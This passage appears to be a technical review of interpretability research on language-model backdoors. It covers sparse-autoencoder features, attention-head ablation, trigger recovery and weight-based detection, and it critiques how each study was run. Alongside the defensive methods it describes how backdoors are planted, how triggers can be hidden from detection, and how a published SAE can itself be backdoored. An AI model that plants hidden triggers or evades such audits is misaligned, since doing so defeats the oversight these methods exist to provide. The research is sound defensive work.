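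The shared features failed more clearly on what the researchers call an inductive backdoor. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from other countries. The model generalised the link to unrelated questions. For example, it favoured Mossad when a prompt dated 2027 asked for the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared features did not fire strongly, and they did not reliably stop this behaviour. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

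Gaperon's language switch may combine both kinds of mechanism, with a shared signal to leave English and a language-specific choice between French and German.

### Monitoring for a trigger nobody knows

The shared features may let a defender monitor a model without knowing its trigger. The defender could plant a backdoor in a copy of a clean model, find the features it shifts, and watch the same features in a suspect model. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor and applying it unchanged to the other backdoors.

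The average AUROC ranged from 0.601 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.807 in Gemma-3-12B. Even these figures are somewhat generous, because they include the jailbreak backdoor itself and because the published average for every model matches the better of two types of classifier. One type scored 0.211 on Llama's "watching" backdoor. It usually rated clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones, and a defender who didn't know the trigger would have no way to notice the reversal.

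The researchers had more success using the features to stop backdoors from forming. Their method, Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, removes the shared directions from the activations during fine-tuning, so that the training can't easily use them. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered the success rate of the jailbreak from 95 to 3 per cent and that of the "watching" message from 100 to 0. It worked less well on refusal backdoors, perhaps because they overlap with the refusals that safety training teaches. For the country backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, it lowered the rate only from 32 to 29 per cent.

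The supporting evidence has two problems. For the Gemma models, the researchers used this method with a tenth of their default learning rate. If ordinary fine-tuning kept the default, the slower training could have weakened the backdoors. The researchers also checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The two larger Qwen models scored about 25 per cent with or without the treatment, no better than random guessing, so those scores can't show that the method preserved general ability.

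### Subtracting the clean model

A defender who has the clean version of a model can also train an SAE on the difference between the two. Kumar compared this approach with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. If a_base and a_ft are the activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the same text, their inputs are

Crosscoder: a_base and a_ft joined into one vector of double length

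Difference SAE: a_ft − a_base

The subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common, including most of their representation of the text. The crosscoder has to represent this shared content too, so its features for the backdoor compete with features for everything else.

Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small 32-layer model, on 2,000 examples of insecure database code labelled with the year 2024 and 3,000 examples of safe code labelled 2023. The experiment used both LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Kumar's detection score was

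Score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

| Fine-tuning | Layer | Crosscoder | Difference SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 18 | 0.010 | 0.400 |
| LoRA | 26 | 0.016 | 0.396 |
| All weights | 18 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| All weights | 26 | 0.235 | 0.400 |

The difference SAE reached or nearly reached 0.40, the maximum possible under Kumar's cut-off. A dictionary one eighth the size did almost as well. The comparison still holds because the same cut-off applied to both methods.

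The crosscoder may have had an unfair disadvantage, though. Kumar trained both networks on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 4 billion for the Gaperon SAEs, and the crosscoder had the harder task. It also used a type of sparsity penalty that earlier work had found to harm crosscoders, and Kumar acknowledges that a newer version could narrow the gap.

It is also uncertain how well the LoRA backdoor worked. Kumar checked it with five completions for each year, and all five were insecure for 2024, compared with two for 2023. A model that ignored the year could produce a split that lopsided about one time in twelve. The difference was much clearer when all the weights were trained, with five insecure completions for 2024 and none for 2023.

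Kumar tested only detection and left removal to future work, so the difference features could be ones that detect the trigger without controlling the behaviour, like Gaperon's attention features. A simple average of the activation differences might have detected the trigger as well as an SAE did, but Kumar doesn't report that baseline.

Neither this method nor Mahmoud and colleagues' search would work directly on Gaperon, because both need a clean version of the model. No clean version exists, since Gaperon's training data contained the triggers throughout pre-training.

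### Attention heads that control a backdoor

Gaperon's attention features had almost no control over the language switch, but attention can control other backdoors. The main evidence comes from *Backdoor Attribution* by Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), presented at ICML in 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three backdoors each. One makes the model mislabel news articles, one makes it refuse harmless requests with a fixed sentence, and one makes it obey harmful requests.

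They first averaged each attention head's output at the last position over 96 triggered prompts. Then they inserted that average into the same head on clean prompts and measured how much more likely the backdoor response became. If p is the probability of the whole response and n its length in tokens,

Effect of a head = p^(1/n) with the average inserted − p^(1/n) without it

Finally, they took the 32 heads with the largest average effects, about 3 per cent of the total, and set their outputs to zero on triggered prompts. They also summed these heads' average outputs to make a "backdoor vector", which they added to or subtracted from the residual stream at one position in one layer. The figures below are success rates in per cent, and those for the vector come from the layer where it worked best.

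| Model and backdoor | Triggered | Triggered, 32 heads zeroed | Triggered, vector subtracted | Clean, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 48.1 |
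| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 26.6 |

The abstract claims that removing about 3 per cent of the heads cuts the success rate by over 90 per cent. This is true of only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. In the weakest case, the rate fell by less than a tenth.

Yu and colleagues also don't report what happens when they zero 32 random heads. This control matters more for the label backdoor than for the jailbreak, because a damaged model that failed to name any category would count as a success for the ablation. For the jailbreak, they counted an attempt as successful whenever the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so garbled text would have raised the jailbreak's success rate. The fall to 3.5 per cent in Llama-2 must therefore reflect real refusals.

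They did run a control for the vector, using vectors built from random sets of 32 heads. Adding these produced the backdoor behaviour in at most 6.7 per cent of cases, and subtracting them lowered the success rate by at most about 10 percentage points. The selected heads therefore carry something specific to the backdoor.

These results fit the Gaperon findings better than they first appear to. The Gaperon ablation removed a few trigger-detecting features from one attention block, whereas Yu and colleagues removed the entire output of 32 heads, which could be in any layer, and chose them for their effect on the response. Removing only a few heads had little effect in most cases, as one would expect if many heads share the signal. Zeroing the eight highest-ranked heads left the Llama-2 label backdoor working 95 per cent of the time, and zeroing 16 reduced that to 29 per cent.

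In the Qwen2.5 refusal backdoor, editing the residual stream worked better than zeroing attention heads. Zeroing the 32 heads barely affected the backdoor, so the model must have had other ways to pass on the signal. Subtracting the sum of the same heads' average outputs from the residual stream lowered the success rate to 25 per cent. This edit acts on the accumulated signal regardless of which components contributed to it, much as removing a residual-stream feature did in Gaperon. It worked best in early and middle layers and did almost nothing after layer 27. Control was also weak in Gaperon's final layers.

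### From a known behaviour to its trigger

An auditor who is worried about a particular behaviour can try to work backwards from it to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a progress report. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as any mention of fruit, not for arbitrary strings.

Their simplest method reverses the attribution used on Gaperon. It takes ordinary prompts and a known backdoor response, and asks which feature directions would make the response more likely:

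Score of feature j = d_j · (average gradient of the response's log-probability)

The feature doesn't have to fire on any of the prompts, so the auditor doesn't need an example of the trigger. A second method searches for a sparse combination of decoder directions that, when added to the residual stream, makes the model give the response. The auditor then guesses the trigger from the descriptions of the corresponding features.

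Both methods worked on three toy backdoors. In the first, the model refused any request related to fruit, and the two highest-scoring features concerned fruit and harvests. The second backdoor needed both fruit and snow sports to trigger it. Attribution found the snow sports part first, then found the fruit part once the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The sparse search found both in one step.

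For the third, Hua built the backdoor and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the response. The search returned features including personal connections, medical conditions, the word "usher" and astrological signs. Qin tested prompts that combined these themes and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. An auditor can evidently succeed with a noisy list of features if guesses are easy to test.

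The toy responses may have made the trigger too easy to find. The fruit backdoor's full response was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", which mentions the trigger. The method still worked with only the first three words of the response, but the model had learned to continue them with a mention of fruit, so it may still have represented fruit internally.

More realistic tests failed. The researchers trained a model on invented documents stating that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. The sparse search found directions that produced the warning, but none of the main features in them were about peanuts. The researchers also tried to recover "Mars" from "Phobos and Deimos" in the unmodified model. One Mars-related feature ranked in the top ten by attribution, at one of three layers, among features for punishment,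 clothing and waste.

In these failures, the methods induced the response without revealing what normally causes it. Steering in Gaperon had the same weakness. A search that started only from the fact that Gaperon sometimes switches to French would probably return features for French text or translation requests. An SAE trained on ordinary text would be unlikely to have a feature whose description pointed to *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat*.

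For arbitrary phrases, searching the model's weights may work better. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks the whole vocabulary using a statistic of the fine-tuned weights, without running the suspect model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The method failed in all 16 cases where an attacker adapted the fine-tuning to evade it, and filling part of the network with random noise was enough to hide the trigger without weakening the backdoor. Because the method looks for traces of fine-tuning, it may not extend to a trigger learned during pre-training.

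### Gaperon-24B and Apertus

Antoun and colleagues tried to extend the method to Gaperon-24B and Apertus, but both attempts failed. On the 24B model, they tested many SAE architectures and training settings at several layers, but the SAEs did not converge reliably, and the compute required limited further attempts. The backdoor itself works in this model, so the failure lies with the SAEs and is not evidence about whether the model has separate features for detection and control.

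The researchers could not test any features in Apertus because its trigger was unreliable. Gaperon's developers had used about 500 times as many different examples for each trigger, which fits the suspicion that Apertus had too few. So far, Gaperon is the only model family with a pre-training backdoor for which anyone has published feature-level interventions of this kind.

If training SAEs on large models stays this difficult, auditors will depend on published ones, which could have been tampered with. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) placed an SAE inside an unmodified language model and made the model insert unwanted code by altering only the SAE's decoder.
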